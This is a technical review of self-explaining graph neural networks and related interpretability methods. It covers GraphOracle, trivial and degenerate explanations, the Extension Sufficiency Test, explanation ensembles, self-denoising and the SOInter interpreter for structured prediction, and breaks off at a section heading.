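A subgraph selected from one molecule explains one prediction, so finding out what a GNN generally treats as mutagenic would require looking through hundreds of such explanations. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces GraphOracle, which instead learns a ranking of subgraphs for each class.

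GraphOracle collects candidate subgraphs before training by taking random walks of 9 or 10 steps from the best-connected nodes. A GNN turns the candidates and the input graphs into vectors, and GraphOracle computes each input's similarity to every candidate. Fully connected layers predict the class from these similarities. An additional loss encourages each candidate to contribute clearly to one class. To explain a class, GraphOracle lists the subgraphs with the largest weights for that class in the last layer.

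On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, the top subgraph for the mutagenic class was the nitro group, which ProtGNN's top prototype missed. Liu and colleagues also measured test accuracy:

| Dataset | GIN (no explanations) | ProtGNN | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 88.0% | 78.0% | 91.0% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.9% | 80.4% | 76.1% |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.4% | 79.6% | 83.4% |
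| BA-2Motifs (planted motifs) | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| HIN (contacts in a hospital) | 86.3% | 86.1% | 88.2% |

The MUTAG test set has only about 20 molecules, so GraphOracle's lead over GIN is less than one molecule per run. On Mutagenicity, which is more than twenty times larger, GraphOracle lost almost six points.

To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues took the quarter of GraphOracle's subgraphs whose weights differed most between classes. On MUTAG, removing these subgraphs' similarities lowered the probability of the correct class by 32.4 points, while keeping only these similarities lowered it by 0.2. For ProtGNN's prototypes, the drops were 1.4 and 5.0 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that ProtGNN's prototypes don't explain its classes faithfully. But on Mutagenicity, ProtGNN's probabilities changed by at most 0.1 points in either test. Its prototypes may still matter there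 but be interchangeable, so that any quarter of them is enough.

GraphOracle takes each subgraph's importance from the second of its two fully connected layers, which is questionable because the first layer can combine all the similarities, so a weight in the second need not correspond to a single subgraph. The test above suggests that the ranking is useful anyway, though Liu and colleagues did not compare it with removing a random quarter. A high similarity also doesn't mean that the molecule contains the subgraph, because GraphOracle compares only their vectors.

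### When no small subgraph is the reason

GraphOracle's top subgraph for the non-mutagenic class was a carbon chain, but mutagenic molecules contain carbon chains too. Non-mutagenic molecules differ in having no nitro group, and a subgraph cannot show that something is missing from the molecule. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* that subgraphs are the wrong unit for a wide range of such rules.

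A *trivial explanation* is a subgraph of the smallest size that, on its own, still receives the same label as the whole graph. Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT's loss is lowest exactly when all its explanations are trivial, provided that the classifier is always right and every edge has a keep-probability of either 1 or r. An edge at r adds nothing to the loss, while a selected edge, which has a keep-probability of 1, adds ln(1/r), or 0.69 for r = 0.5. Since the predictions are already perfect, the loss is lowest when GSAT selects as few edges as will preserve the label, even though it has no fixed size limit.

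This works well when the label depends on whether the graph contains a motif. If the graph contains the motif, the motif is the trivial explanation, and adding back other parts of the graph can't change the label.

Azzolin and colleagues then compare trivial explanations with a standard definition of faithfulness, which has two parts. An explanation has high *sufficiency* if changing the rest of the graph rarely changes the prediction, and high *necessity* if changing the explanation itself often does:

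sufficiency = exp(−share of changes outside the explanation that alter the label)

necessity = 1 − exp(−share of changes inside the explanation that alter the label)

Sufficiency is 1 when no change outside the selected subgraph affects the prediction. Necessity is 0 when no change inside the subgraph affects the prediction, and rises to only about 0.63 when every such change does. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0 if either is 0.

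A trivial explanation can have a faithfulness of zero. For example, if a classifier outputs "yes" for any graph with at least one edge, then any single edge of a triangle is a trivial explanation. That edge is fully sufficient, because the output stays "yes" whatever happens to the other two edges. But the output also stays "yes" if that edge is deleted, because the other two remain, so its necessity is 0 and therefore its faithfulness is too.

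This result reflects the definition as much as the explanation. "There is an edge here" is a good reason for the answer, and it fails the definition only because there are other equally good reasons. To score above zero here, an explanation would have to include every edge in the graph.

A second, more convincing example is a classifier that answers "yes" if *every* node has a neighbour. It answers "yes" for the triangle, and the smallest subgraph that gets the same answer is again a single edge with its two nodes. The two classifiers follow different rules but have the same trivial explanations for every graph on which they agree, so a person who saw only the explanations could not tell them apart.

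Explanations of negative answers are even more misleading. In a graph with three nodes and one edge, the rule that every node has a neighbour fails because the third node has none. But any node has no neighbour once it is cut out of the graph, so all three are equally valid trivial explanations. The explanation may therefore select one of the two connected nodes, which have nothing to do with the answer.

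A stricter kind of explanation, the *prime implicant*, avoids this confusion. It is a minimal subgraph that guarantees the answer however much of the rest of the graph is added back. For the "every node" rule, it must contain an edge at every node, so a graph of 100 nodes needs at least 50 edges. Explanations of counting rules can also be large. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and a graph has 30 red and 20 blue. One red node is a trivial explanation, but a prime implicant needs 20 red nodes to match all the blue ones, and there are about 30 million ways to choose them. None of these choices expresses the rule as clearly as "red ≥ blue". Finding prime implicants is also generally impractical, because it involves checking the model's output on all possible subgraphs.

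A trained network doesn't exactly meet the theorem's ideal conditions, but GSAT had similar problems in practice. Its predictions were right 99% of the time on graphs with this red-and-blue rule, yet most of its edge scores stayed close to 0.3, the base rate Azzolin and colleagues chose. The highlighted edges formed no recognisable pattern.

### Adding a channel for rules

Azzolin and colleagues propose *Dual-Channel GNNs*, which handle motifs and counts separately. One channel is a self-explaining GNN such as GSAT. The other sums the features of all nodes and applies a linear model to the totals, so its weights can express a rule such as "red ≥ blue". A small network combines the two channels' outputs and learns how much to rely on each. The channels first train separately for 20 passes through the data, then the whole system trains together.

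The combining network could cause leakage. If the rule channel outputs 0.6 for one red node and 0.8 for two, the network can use the difference to build its own rule, and the linear model's weights no longer show what the system does. To prevent this, Azzolin and colleagues gradually push the outputs towards 0 or 1 during training. They tested this on graphs that are positive if they contain a ring and at least two red nodes. Without the push, the system reached 95% accuracy, but the rule channel's average threshold was 0.17 red nodes, which doesn't match the task. With it, accuracy was 100% and the threshold was 1.23, which in whole numbers means at least two.

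The next table shows results for GSAT on three artificial tasks. The last two columns give the Dual-Channel system's accuracy with one channel switched off.

| Task | GSAT alone | Dual-Channel GSAT | Channel it relied on | Rule channel off | Subgraph channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many red nodes as blue | 99% | 100% | rule | 50% | 100% |
| A ring and at least two red nodes | 99% | 100% | both | 60% | 50% |
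| One of three motifs | 93% | 93% | subgraph | 93% | 34% |

The system chose the appropriate channel each time, and switching that channel off showed that the prediction depended on it. A second channel also helped on unfamiliar graphs, particularly with SMGNN, a simpler network by Azzolin and colleagues that penalises the sum of the edge scores. On the ring task with much larger graphs, SMGNN's accuracy rose from 55% to 93%. On the motif task, where the rule channel provides no useful information, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% under one change of base graphs but fell from 62% to 43% under another.

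On five real datasets, the second channel changed accuracy by two points at most. For a set of compounds tested for activity against HIV, Dual-Channel GSAT relied on the rule channel. Azzolin and colleagues then added a feature that lets the linear model count atoms, and forced the model to use few features. The linear model classified the compounds almost perfectly (an F1 score of 99%), mainly by checking whether they had more than about 13 atoms. GSAT's highlighted bonds did not show that the labels can be predicted from size alone, which a chemist would want to know.

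However, the rule channel's only input is the sum of the node features, which normally contains no information about how the nodes are connected. It therefore can't express "every node has a neighbour", the rule that was the strongest example against subgraphs. Azzolin and colleagues present the linear model as a simple starting point and suggest more capable rule-learners for future work.

They also compared the subgraphs' faithfulness with that of randomly shuffled edge scores, dividing the shuffled explanation's faithfulness by the original's, so 0 is ideal and 1 means the original is no better than random. On the ring task, the second channel lowered SMGNN's ratio from 0.65 to 0.04, presumably because the subgraph no longer had to account for the red nodes. GSAT's ratio fell from 0.42 to 0.39, which was well within the variation between runs.

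On the motif task, GSAT's ratio was 0.78 without the second channel and 0.69 with it. SMGNN's was 1.00 both times, so its selected edges were no more faithful than random ones, even though it classified 93% of the graphs correctly and a subgraph is in theory the ideal explanation for this task. This may be partly because the networks averaged all the nodes equally at the end. On most of the other datasets, Azzolin and colleagues weighted each node by the scores of its edges, so nodes outside the explanation had less influence on the prediction.

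## Tests of whether a selected subgraph explains the prediction

SMGNN was highly accurate on the motif task, even though the edges it highlighted were no more faithful than random ones. This is puzzling because information about the label can reach the classifier only through what the extractor selects. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen and colleagues, 2023) began this line of testing and found weaknesses in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious failure, in which a network is always right but its explanations, called *degenerate explanations*, have nothing to do with how it reached the answer.

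### A private code between extractor and classifier

The extractor processes the whole graph before it selects a subgraph. It can therefore predict the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of subgraph, even if that subgraph is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a dataset contains graphs of red and blue nodes, and a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which aren't connected to anything. Because both are always present, neither gives any information about the label. The extractor selects the violet node when blue has the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier, which sees only the selected node, predicts "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

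| Red nodes | Blue nodes | Selected node | Prediction | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violet | positive | positive |
| 4 | 1 | green | negative | negative |
| 3 | 3 | green | negative | negative |

Every prediction is correct, but a user who looks at the explanations will conclude that violet nodes make a graph positive and won't learn that the model counts red and blue nodes. This is leakage, because the classifier predicts the label solely from which node was selected.

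The code is also arbitrary. If the extractor and classifier both swap the roles of green and violet, accuracy stays the same, so two equally accurate models can give the same explanation for opposite classes.

### Why the training loss can favour a code

Azzolin and colleagues define an *anchor set* as a set of single nodes, one for each class, that all occur in every graph. The green and violet nodes form an anchor set. The researchers prove that whenever such a set exists, a model that uses it as a code can reach the lowest possible *true risk*, which is the average training loss, penalties included, over all the graphs that could occur. The result covers GSAT, SMGNN and three other self-explaining GNNs called LRI, CAL and GMT-lin. It rests on three assumptions:

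- The graph fully determines its label.
- The extractor gives each node either a score of 1 or a fixed low score, which is 0 for SMGNN and CAL and the base rate r for the others.
- The extractor selects at least one node.

In the proof for GSAT, the classification loss is 0 because the code makes every prediction correct. GSAT scores nodes instead of edges here, so only the selected nodes add to the penalty, each by β × ln(1/r). The extractor has to select at least one node, so no explanation can have a lower total loss than a single green or violet node.

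In the experiments with red and blue nodes, β was 0.1 and r was 0.3, so each selected node added about 0.12 to the penalty. In a graph with 30 red and 20 blue nodes, an explanation that guarantees the answer "negative" needs 20 red nodes, which gives a penalty of about 2.4, twenty times the penalty for the code.

A second theorem extends the argument to uninformative subgraphs that don't occur in every graph. The code then assigns several subgraphs to each class, and every graph must contain at least one of the subgraphs assigned to its class. If the correct explanation for each class is at least as large as the largest of these subgraphs, the code's risk is no higher than that of the correct explanation. In molecules, for example, single carbon and hydrogen atoms could serve as a code, and they are smaller than the chemical groups a chemist would give as the explanation.

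The theorems show that a code can be among the best solutions, but not that training will find it. To use a code, the extractor must also be able to solve the entire task alone. Azzolin and colleagues built their models on a type of GNN that can add up information over the whole graph, so their extractors could count the colours. An extractor with information only from each node's neighbourhood would have difficulty using this code, although it could still use another when the evidence is local.

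### Why many faithfulness tests miss it

Sufficiency tests change the graph outside the explanation, necessity tests change it inside, and both check how the prediction changes. Each test allows only certain changes, and a code can still work after those changes. In one example, the extractor has selected the green node in a negative graph.

One common test deletes everything except the explanation, here the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, blue has no majority, so the model again selects green and predicts "negative". The green node therefore counts as sufficient under this test.

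Another test deletes the explanation. Without the green node, the classifier loses the signal it relies on and becomes uncertain, so the node appears necessary. Any code passes this test, because the classifier does depend on the selected node. Azzolin and colleagues therefore consider necessity tests unsuitable for finding degenerate explanations.

Some tests delete random edges outside the explanation, which doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes. Others replace the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph. In the version Azzolin and colleagues tested, the other graph has the same label, so the majority colour is the same and the code doesn't change.

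### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Azzolin and colleagues propose the *Extension Sufficiency Test*, or EST, which allows any combination of nodes and edges outside the explanation to disappear. For a graph G with explanation R, it is

EST(R, G) = the largest difference between the predictions for G and G′, over every G′ that contains R and is part of G

A value of 0 means that the prediction never changes as long as the explanation is present. A large graph has too many versions of G′ to check them all, so EST samples them. It keeps the explanation, keeps each other node with a probability of one half, and then does the same for the remaining edges outside the explanation. It runs the whole model, including the extractor, on the resulting graph. In the experiments, it repeated this 50 times per graph and rejected the explanation if the prediction changed even once. An output close to 50%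 also counted as a change.

In the graph with two red and three blue nodes, the extractor selected violet. If a sample loses two blue nodes and nothing else, blue no longer has the majority, so the extractor switches to green, the prediction changes, and EST rejects the explanation. Blue loses its majority in half of all possible samples of this graph, so 50 attempts are practically certain to expose the code.

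The test is much weaker when one colour dominates. With 20 red and 80 blue nodes, a sample contains about 10 red and 40 blue, so blue almost certainly keeps its majority. The explanation would then pass the test, although it is just as misleading.

To compare the tests, Azzolin and colleagues needed explanations they knew to be degenerate. Someone who controls the training can plant such explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy, and the researchers did this for three models on four datasets.

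The models were GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes and isn't covered by the theorems. The datasets were RBGV (5,000 of the coloured graphs described above), handwritten digits converted to graphs of image patches, 4,337 molecules labelled by mutagenicity, and short texts labelled by sentiment. Each text is a graph of words, and the researchers added one comma and one full stop to it as unconnected nodes. The table shows the share of degenerate explanations that each test rejected, as a range over the three models, so higher is better.

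| What the test changes | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes everything outside the explanation | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Deletes the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Deletes edges outside the explanation | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swaps the rest with another graph's | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Alters the relevance scores | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
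| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

EST was the only test that did at least moderately well on every dataset, but it accepted about half of the degenerate explanations for the coloured graphs. When Azzolin and colleagues drew more samples for GSAT on these graphs, the share that EST rejected rose to about 65%, while the other tests either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17%. Graphs with a large majority of one colour probably account for many of the degenerate explanations that EST still accepted.

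A test could score 100% in this table by rejecting everything, so the researchers also tried explanations that contained all the relevant information, such as every red node in a negative graph. EST wrongly rejected only 1% of these on the coloured graphs and 1% to 7% on the digits. The test that swaps the rest of the graph wrongly rejected 35% to 93% of them, so its 99% scores on digits and molecules are little evidence that it can tell good explanations from bad ones.

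If EST could check every possible G′, it would accept all prime implicants, the minimal subgraphs that guarantee the prediction whatever else is present. It would reject trivial explanations that are not prime implicants. Azzolin and colleagues leave open whether a prime implicant can be degenerate.

EST can also reject a good explanation because the thinned graph looks unlike anything in the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms so that fewer users are deceived. EST doesn't penalize irrelevant extra nodes, and an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes.

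### Codes that appear in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three models with their usual losses, choosing settings that favour small explanations. They cut the share of nodes DIR keeps from 50% to 1% on the coloured graphs and from 60% to 10% on the texts. They left DIR out on the digits and molecules, where its accuracy was too low for its explanations to be worth analysing. The last column describes the explanations in the runs they published as examples.

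| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | What the extractor selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100% | 59.3% | one red or one blue node |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | the violet node or one blue node |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
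| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | individual atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | individual atoms, often carbon or hydrogen |
| Texts | GSAT | 84.0% | 0% | the whole text |
| Texts | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | punctuation or very common words |
| Texts | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |

In seven of these ten cases, EST rejected about half of the explanations or more. This rejection rate isn't the frequency of private codes, because EST also rejects explanations that are merely incomplete. For the coloured graphs, for example, GSAT selected a red node for negative graphs and a blue one for positive graphs. Those are the right colours, but GSAT left out most of the nodes that the model had to count.

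Four cases look like actual codes, because for at least one class the extractor selected something unrelated to the task. In the published run on the coloured graphs, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes when a graph was negative and nothing when it was positive. An empty explanation can evidently be a signal too, although the theorem assumes that the extractor always selects at least one node. On the digits, SMGNN ranked the digit's patches slightly below the background on average (an AUC of 43.2%).

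The older tests missed some of these natural failures completely. The test that deletes everything outside the explanation rejected no explanations in the published SMGNN run on coloured graphs, where EST rejected 99% of those for negative graphs. For DIR, the rates were 0% and 47%. The older test's results varied greatly between runs of the same model, so a researcher who trained only once could easily have missed the failure.

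These experiments show that codes arise without anyone intending them, but they are weaker evidence of how common codes are in practice. The task on the coloured graphs is counting, for which no small subgraph is a good explanation, and DIR normally keeps far more nodes. The result for GSAT on molecules also seems to depend on the set-up, since GSAT ranked the relevant bonds almost perfectly when Miao and colleagues had it score edges instead of atoms.

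Researchers who explain text classifiers by selecting words had already described the same problem by 2019. One of their remedies was to train an additional network to predict the label from the unselected words, which pushes the extractor to select every word that helps predict the label. According to Azzolin and colleagues, DIR includes a similar mechanism but still highlighted commas and full stops. The remedy also encourages the extractor to select more than necessary.

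### Redundant edges and disagreement between runs

A strong penalty on explanation size encourages codes, but a weak one also has a drawback. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) investigated why the same kind of model gives different explanations when retrained with a different random seed, the number that sets its random starting point. They released trained models from ten runs of each of four designs: GSAT, SMGNN, CAL, and GAT, an attention-based network with no penalty on explanation size.

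They trace the disagreement to *redundant* edges, which the extractor keeps even though the prediction doesn't need them. A weak penalty does little to remove these edges, and chance determines which ones score high. The relevant edges are more stable because the model needs them to predict correctly in every run.

Increasing the penalty doesn't solve this. The relevant part of one graph may be much larger than that of another, so a penalty strong enough to remove every redundant edge from one can remove necessary edges from the other. Designers usually choose the penalty's strength by accuracy on validation data, so they tend to settle on a weak one. Tai and colleagues conclude that redundancy is difficult to eliminate and propose reducing its effects with an *explanation ensemble*, which combines the edge scores of several separately trained models.

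Suppose five models all give a relevant edge a score of 0.9, but only one gives a redundant edge 0.9 and the other four give it 0.2. Averaging the scores leaves the relevant edge at 0.9 and gives the redundant one 0.34. However, an ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation as a single model, and it can't remove an irrelevant edge that all five models score highly.

### Training a model to repeat its explanation

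In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) look for unreliable edges within a single model. They feed the model its own explanation as a new input and compare the edge scores from the two passes. If the explanation contains what the model needs, the second pass should produce the same scores. They add the difference between the two sets of scores, such as the average absolute change per edge, to the training loss.

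*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai and three colleagues, May 2026) compares this training with *self-denoising*, a correction described below that needs less computation. The table gives the AUC of the edge rankings on two sets of molecules, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Benzene: original | Self-consistency training | Self-denoising | Mutagenicity: original | Self-consistency training | Self-denoising |
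|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5% | 85.1% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| CAL | 77.6% | 88.7% | 79.1% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.9% |
| SMGNN | 84.4% | 90.1% | 88.1% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| GSAT | 90.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.1% |

Self-consistency training improved the ranking in seven of the eight cases, including an 11-point gain for CAL on Benzene. It also made predictions from the explanation alone match the original predictions more often. For GSAT on Mutagenicity, the mismatch rate fell from 1.11% to 0.17%.

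GAT on Mutagenicity is the exception. After self-consistency training, its average edge score was 99.99%, so it marked practically every edge as important. Feeding this explanation back changes almost nothing, because it is almost the original graph. The mismatch rate therefore fell to 0% even though the ranking became ten points worse. Adding a penalty on the size of the explanation raised the ranking to 98.3% and lowered the average edge score to about 10%. Self-consistency training therefore needs some pressure towards small explanations, although strong pressure also encourages codes.

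### Correcting the scores with a second pass

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* also explains why some edge scores change between passes although the model stays the same. In the second pass, the scores from the first pass weaken some messages between nodes, which changes the node vectors the extractor uses to calculate the edge scores.

To explain why scores can change while those of important edges mostly don't, Tai and his co-authors suggest that the model gives some edges a fixed signal, based on the features of their own nodes, that marks them as important or unimportant. Other edges have no such signal, so their scores depend on their surroundings.

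To test this, the researchers trained SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with increasingly strong size penalties. They measured how closely each edge's change in score followed the average change of the edges next to it. With weak penalties, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges, as hypothesized. As the penalty grew, the correlation increased for important edges, and at the highest setting it could exceed that of the unimportant ones. Accuracy fell from around 95–97% to 81%. The researchers interpret this to mean that a very strong penalty prevents the model from maintaining a stable signal even for the edges it needs.

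The evidence is only suggestive. Neighbouring edges share a node, so their scores partly depend on the same vector and would tend to change together under many other explanations. The researchers acknowledge that they infer the three kinds of edges from behaviour and haven't proved the cause.

Self-denoising doesn't depend on the hypothesis being right. It runs the model once more on its own explanation and lowers the score of every edge that changed:

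new score = first score × (1 − η × absolute change in score)

with negative results set to 0. The factor η controls the strength of the correction. Suppose a relevant edge scores 0.80 in the first pass and 0.78 in the second, and an irrelevant one scores 0.85 and then 0.35. The original explanation ranks the irrelevant edge higher. With η = 1, the relevant edge drops slightly to 0.78 and the irrelevant one to 0.43, so the order is now correct.

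The correction requires no retraining and takes 4% to 6% more computation. In the main experiments, it improved the ranking for all 16 combinations of the four models and four datasets, by up to 3.9 points. Many of the gains were small because the original rankings were already above 96%. The correction also improved the ranking in almost all the experiments with two other kinds of GNN. The researchers recommend an η of 0.5 or 1, because a very large value also suppresses relevant edges. Combining self-denoising with an ensemble generally works slightly better than using the ensemble alone.

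These gains reflect closer agreement with the edges people consider relevant, but faithfulness didn't improve as reliably. For GAT on Mutagenicity, the share of graphs whose prediction changed when the model saw only the explanation rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. The researchers attribute such results partly to a bias in the measure, which favours explanations full of redundant edges, and partly to the unfamiliar scores that the correction produces. Retraining the final classifier on the corrected scores for ten passes through the data raised accuracy in all 16 combinations, though some of that gain may come from the extra training itself.

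If a designer corrects an explanation afterwards but the model still predicts from the original scores, the cleaner explanation shows the user something other than what the classifier received. If the model predicts from the corrected scores, the explanation is again part of the computation, but some predictions may change. A designer who wants a self-explaining model should use the corrected scores for prediction and measure the accuracy again.

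### Would self-consistency reveal a private code?

The self-denoising experiments used datasets in which a known motif or chemical group is the correct explanation, and none of the models had a known code. For now, then, we can only reason about whether self-consistency can detect a code, and the coloured graphs suggest that it often can't.

If the second pass receives only the selected node, a green node leads the model to select green again, because there is no blue majority. This explanation is therefore perfectly consistent. A violet node also leads the model to select green, because that is its rule for graphs without blue nodes, so this explanation is inconsistent. The check would detect the code in positive graphs but not in negative ones.

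Training for self-consistency could remove even this warning sign. The extractor would only have to learn to select violet when the graph contains nothing else. No such graph occurs in the data, so this extra rule would not reduce accuracy. The model would then be consistent for both classes, but its explanations would be no more faithful.

The check is even weaker if it reduces the influence of unselected parts instead of deleting them, as self-denoising does with edges. If every red and blue node kept 30% of its weight, a majority of 30 to 20 would become 9 to 6, and an extractor that compares the totals would make the same choice as before. The green or violet node's high score would not change, so self-denoising would leave it intact.

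EST has a better chance of detecting the code because it keeps the explanation fixed and varies the evidence around it, which the code depends on. Comparing separately trained models might also help. Nothing in the task favours violet over green as the sign for "positive", so different runs could learn opposite codes. In that case, an ensemble would show that the models select different nodes as important.

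## Explaining one output in structured prediction

A graph network that classifies a molecule returns one label, so its explanation only has to account for that label. In *structured prediction*, a model returns many outputs that depend on each other. A tagger gives every word in a sentence a part of speech, and neighbouring tags have to make grammatical sense together. A segmentation network gives every pixel in an image a class, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

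Distant outputs can also depend on each other. *Learning Energy-Based Approximate Inference Networks for Structured Applications in NLP* (Tu, 2021) gives the example of a text that mentions "Tanjug" twice. The second mention could be a person or an organisation, but the first is clearly an organisation, so a good tagger labels both as organisations. The reason for the second label is therefore in another part of the text.

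### How one tag affects another

The word "flowers" is a verb in "The plant flowers" and a noun in "They plant flowers".

A tagger can make this distinction with an *energy function*, which gives a low number to tags that fit the words and each other. The tagger chooses the set of tags with the lowest energy. In a common design, the linear-chain *conditional random field* or CRF, the energy is a sum of two kinds of terms:

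energy = sum of word–tag terms + sum of terms for neighbouring tags

Suppose the penalty for calling "flowers" a verb is 0.5, because it is more often a noun. The penalty is 3 for a verb straight after "the" or a noun straight after "they", 1 for two nouns in a row, 2 for two verbs in a row, and 0 for everything else.

| Tags of "plant" and "flowers" | Energy after "The" | Energy after "They" |
|---|---|---|
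| noun, verb | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| noun, noun | 1 | 4 |
| verb, noun | 3 | 0 |
| verb, verb | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The tagger labels "flowers" as a verb in "The plant flowers" and as a noun in "They plant flowers". No term in the energy connects the first word to the last tag, but the first word affects the tag of "plant", which affects the tag of "flowers".

Explaining the last tag separately can mislead in two ways. If a method holds the other tags fixed, the first word seems irrelevant, because the model tags "flowers" as a verb after either word when "plant" is fixed as a noun. If the method lets the other tags change, it finds that the first word matters but doesn't show that it affects the last tag by changing the tag of "plant", so a user who corrects that tag by hand would not expect the tag of "flowers" to change as well.

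*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) points out two further difficulties. A structured output has no single score that each word could contribute to, and removing words can change the correct answer as well as the prediction. The paper's experiments include parsing, which works out how the words of a sentence attach to each other. They avoid the first difficulty by explaining one decision at a time, in this case where a prepositional phrase attaches. In "she saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "with the telescope" may describe the man or how she saw him.

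### SOInter: an interpreter for one target output

*SOInter* (Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee, 2022) also explains one output at a time, but it uses the other outputs to train the interpreter. It treats an already trained predictor as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. For each input, the interpreter selects the features that mattered most to a chosen target output.

The interpreter is a neural network that assigns a probability to each input feature. SOInter draws k features according to these probabilities and builds a mask m that is 1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest. During training, it replaces the draws with a smooth approximation, as GSAT does.

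Let y be the black box's output for the full input x, and ỹ its output for the masked input m·x, in which all unselected features are 0. If the interpreter has selected the right features, the target output should be the same in both. Training can't use this comparison directly, because a black box doesn't reveal how a small change in the mask would affect its answer. SOInter therefore trains a second network, the energy network E, to give low energy to an input paired with the black box's output for it. The interpreter's loss is

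max(0, E(m·x, ỹ with the target changed back to its value in y) − E(m·x, ỹ) + margin)

Suppose the target is the tag of "flowers" in "The plant flowers", and the mask hides "The". The black box now tags the sentence as pronoun, verb, noun. SOInter changes the last tag back to verb, which gives pronoun, verb, verb. With the energies in the right-hand column above, this change raises the energy from 0 to 2.5, so the loss is 2.5 plus the margin. Training then makes the interpreter more likely to select "The". The other outputs affect the loss because the energy network scores the restored tag together with the tags around it. The margin keeps the loss positive, so the interpreter still gets some training signal when the energy network gives both versions the same energy.

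Seyyedsalehi and colleagues first train the energy network on sampled inputs and the black box's answers. They then repeat four steps, usually for fewer than 100 rounds:

1. Update the interpreter to reduce its loss.
2. Run the black box on the newly masked inputs to get ỹ.
3. Find y′, the output to which the energy network gives the lowest energy for each masked input.
4. Update the energy network so that ỹ has lower energy than y′ wherever the two differ.

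The last step is necessary because masked inputs look unlike the inputs from the first stage. Its loss should be

max(0, E(m·x, ỹ) − E(m·x, y′) + second margin)

*SOInter* prints the two energies in the opposite order, which would train the energy network to disagree with the black box. This is presumably a misprint, since the paper's text describes the loss correctly.

SOInter trains the interpreter and the energy network together but leaves the predictor unchanged. It is therefore a post-hoc method, unlike FLINT, which trains the predictor and interpreter jointly. The energy network only approximates the predictor, so its errors can lead the interpreter to select the wrong features.

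### Simulated data with a known answer

To test SOInter, Seyyedsalehi and colleagues generated data from two energy functions of their own. The simpler one has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, each either 0 or 1:

E₁ = (x₁y₁ + x₄)(1 − y₂) + (x₂(1 − y₁) + x₃)y₂

The correct output is the pair with the lowest energy. The features x₃ and x₄ never multiply y₁, so they can affect it only through y₂. Take x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.5:

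| y₁, y₂ | Energy if x₄ = 0 | Energy if x₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising x₄ from 0 to 1 changes the best pair from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first output changes even though it has no direct connection to x₄.

The second energy function has four outputs and includes a sine, an absolute value and an exponential. In both functions only the first four features matter, and the researchers added irrelevant ones to bring the total to 5, 10, 15 or 20. For each dataset they trained a structured prediction energy network, which learns its own energy function, and used it as the black box.

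Seyyedsalehi and colleagues compared SOInter with LIME, Kernel SHAP and L2X. Kernel SHAP estimates each feature's fair share of the prediction, and L2X trains a network to select the features that carry the most information about the output. All three consider only the target output. In the paper's charts, which average five runs, SOInter is better overall at finding the four features. In nearly all cases, the median rank it gives them is also the closest to the ideal of 2.5 (the median of ranks 1 to 4). All the methods generally did worse as the number of irrelevant features grew.

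The test is flawed because it counts the same four features as correct for every input. When x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, which happens for half the inputs, y₁ takes the same value whether y₂ is 0 or 1. Then x₃ and x₄ have no effect on y₁, and a correct explanation would leave them out. An interpreter that always selected the first four features would get a perfect score. This favours SOInter and L2X, which train one network on many inputs and can learn to give the same answer for every input, over LIME and Kernel SHAP, which explain each input separately.

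The charts also don't show whether using the other outputs helped SOInter. LIME and Kernel SHAP query the whole black box, so the predictions they collect already reflect the indirect effect of x₄. A fairer test would compare SOInter with a version whose energy network receives the target output but not the others.

### Tags and pixels

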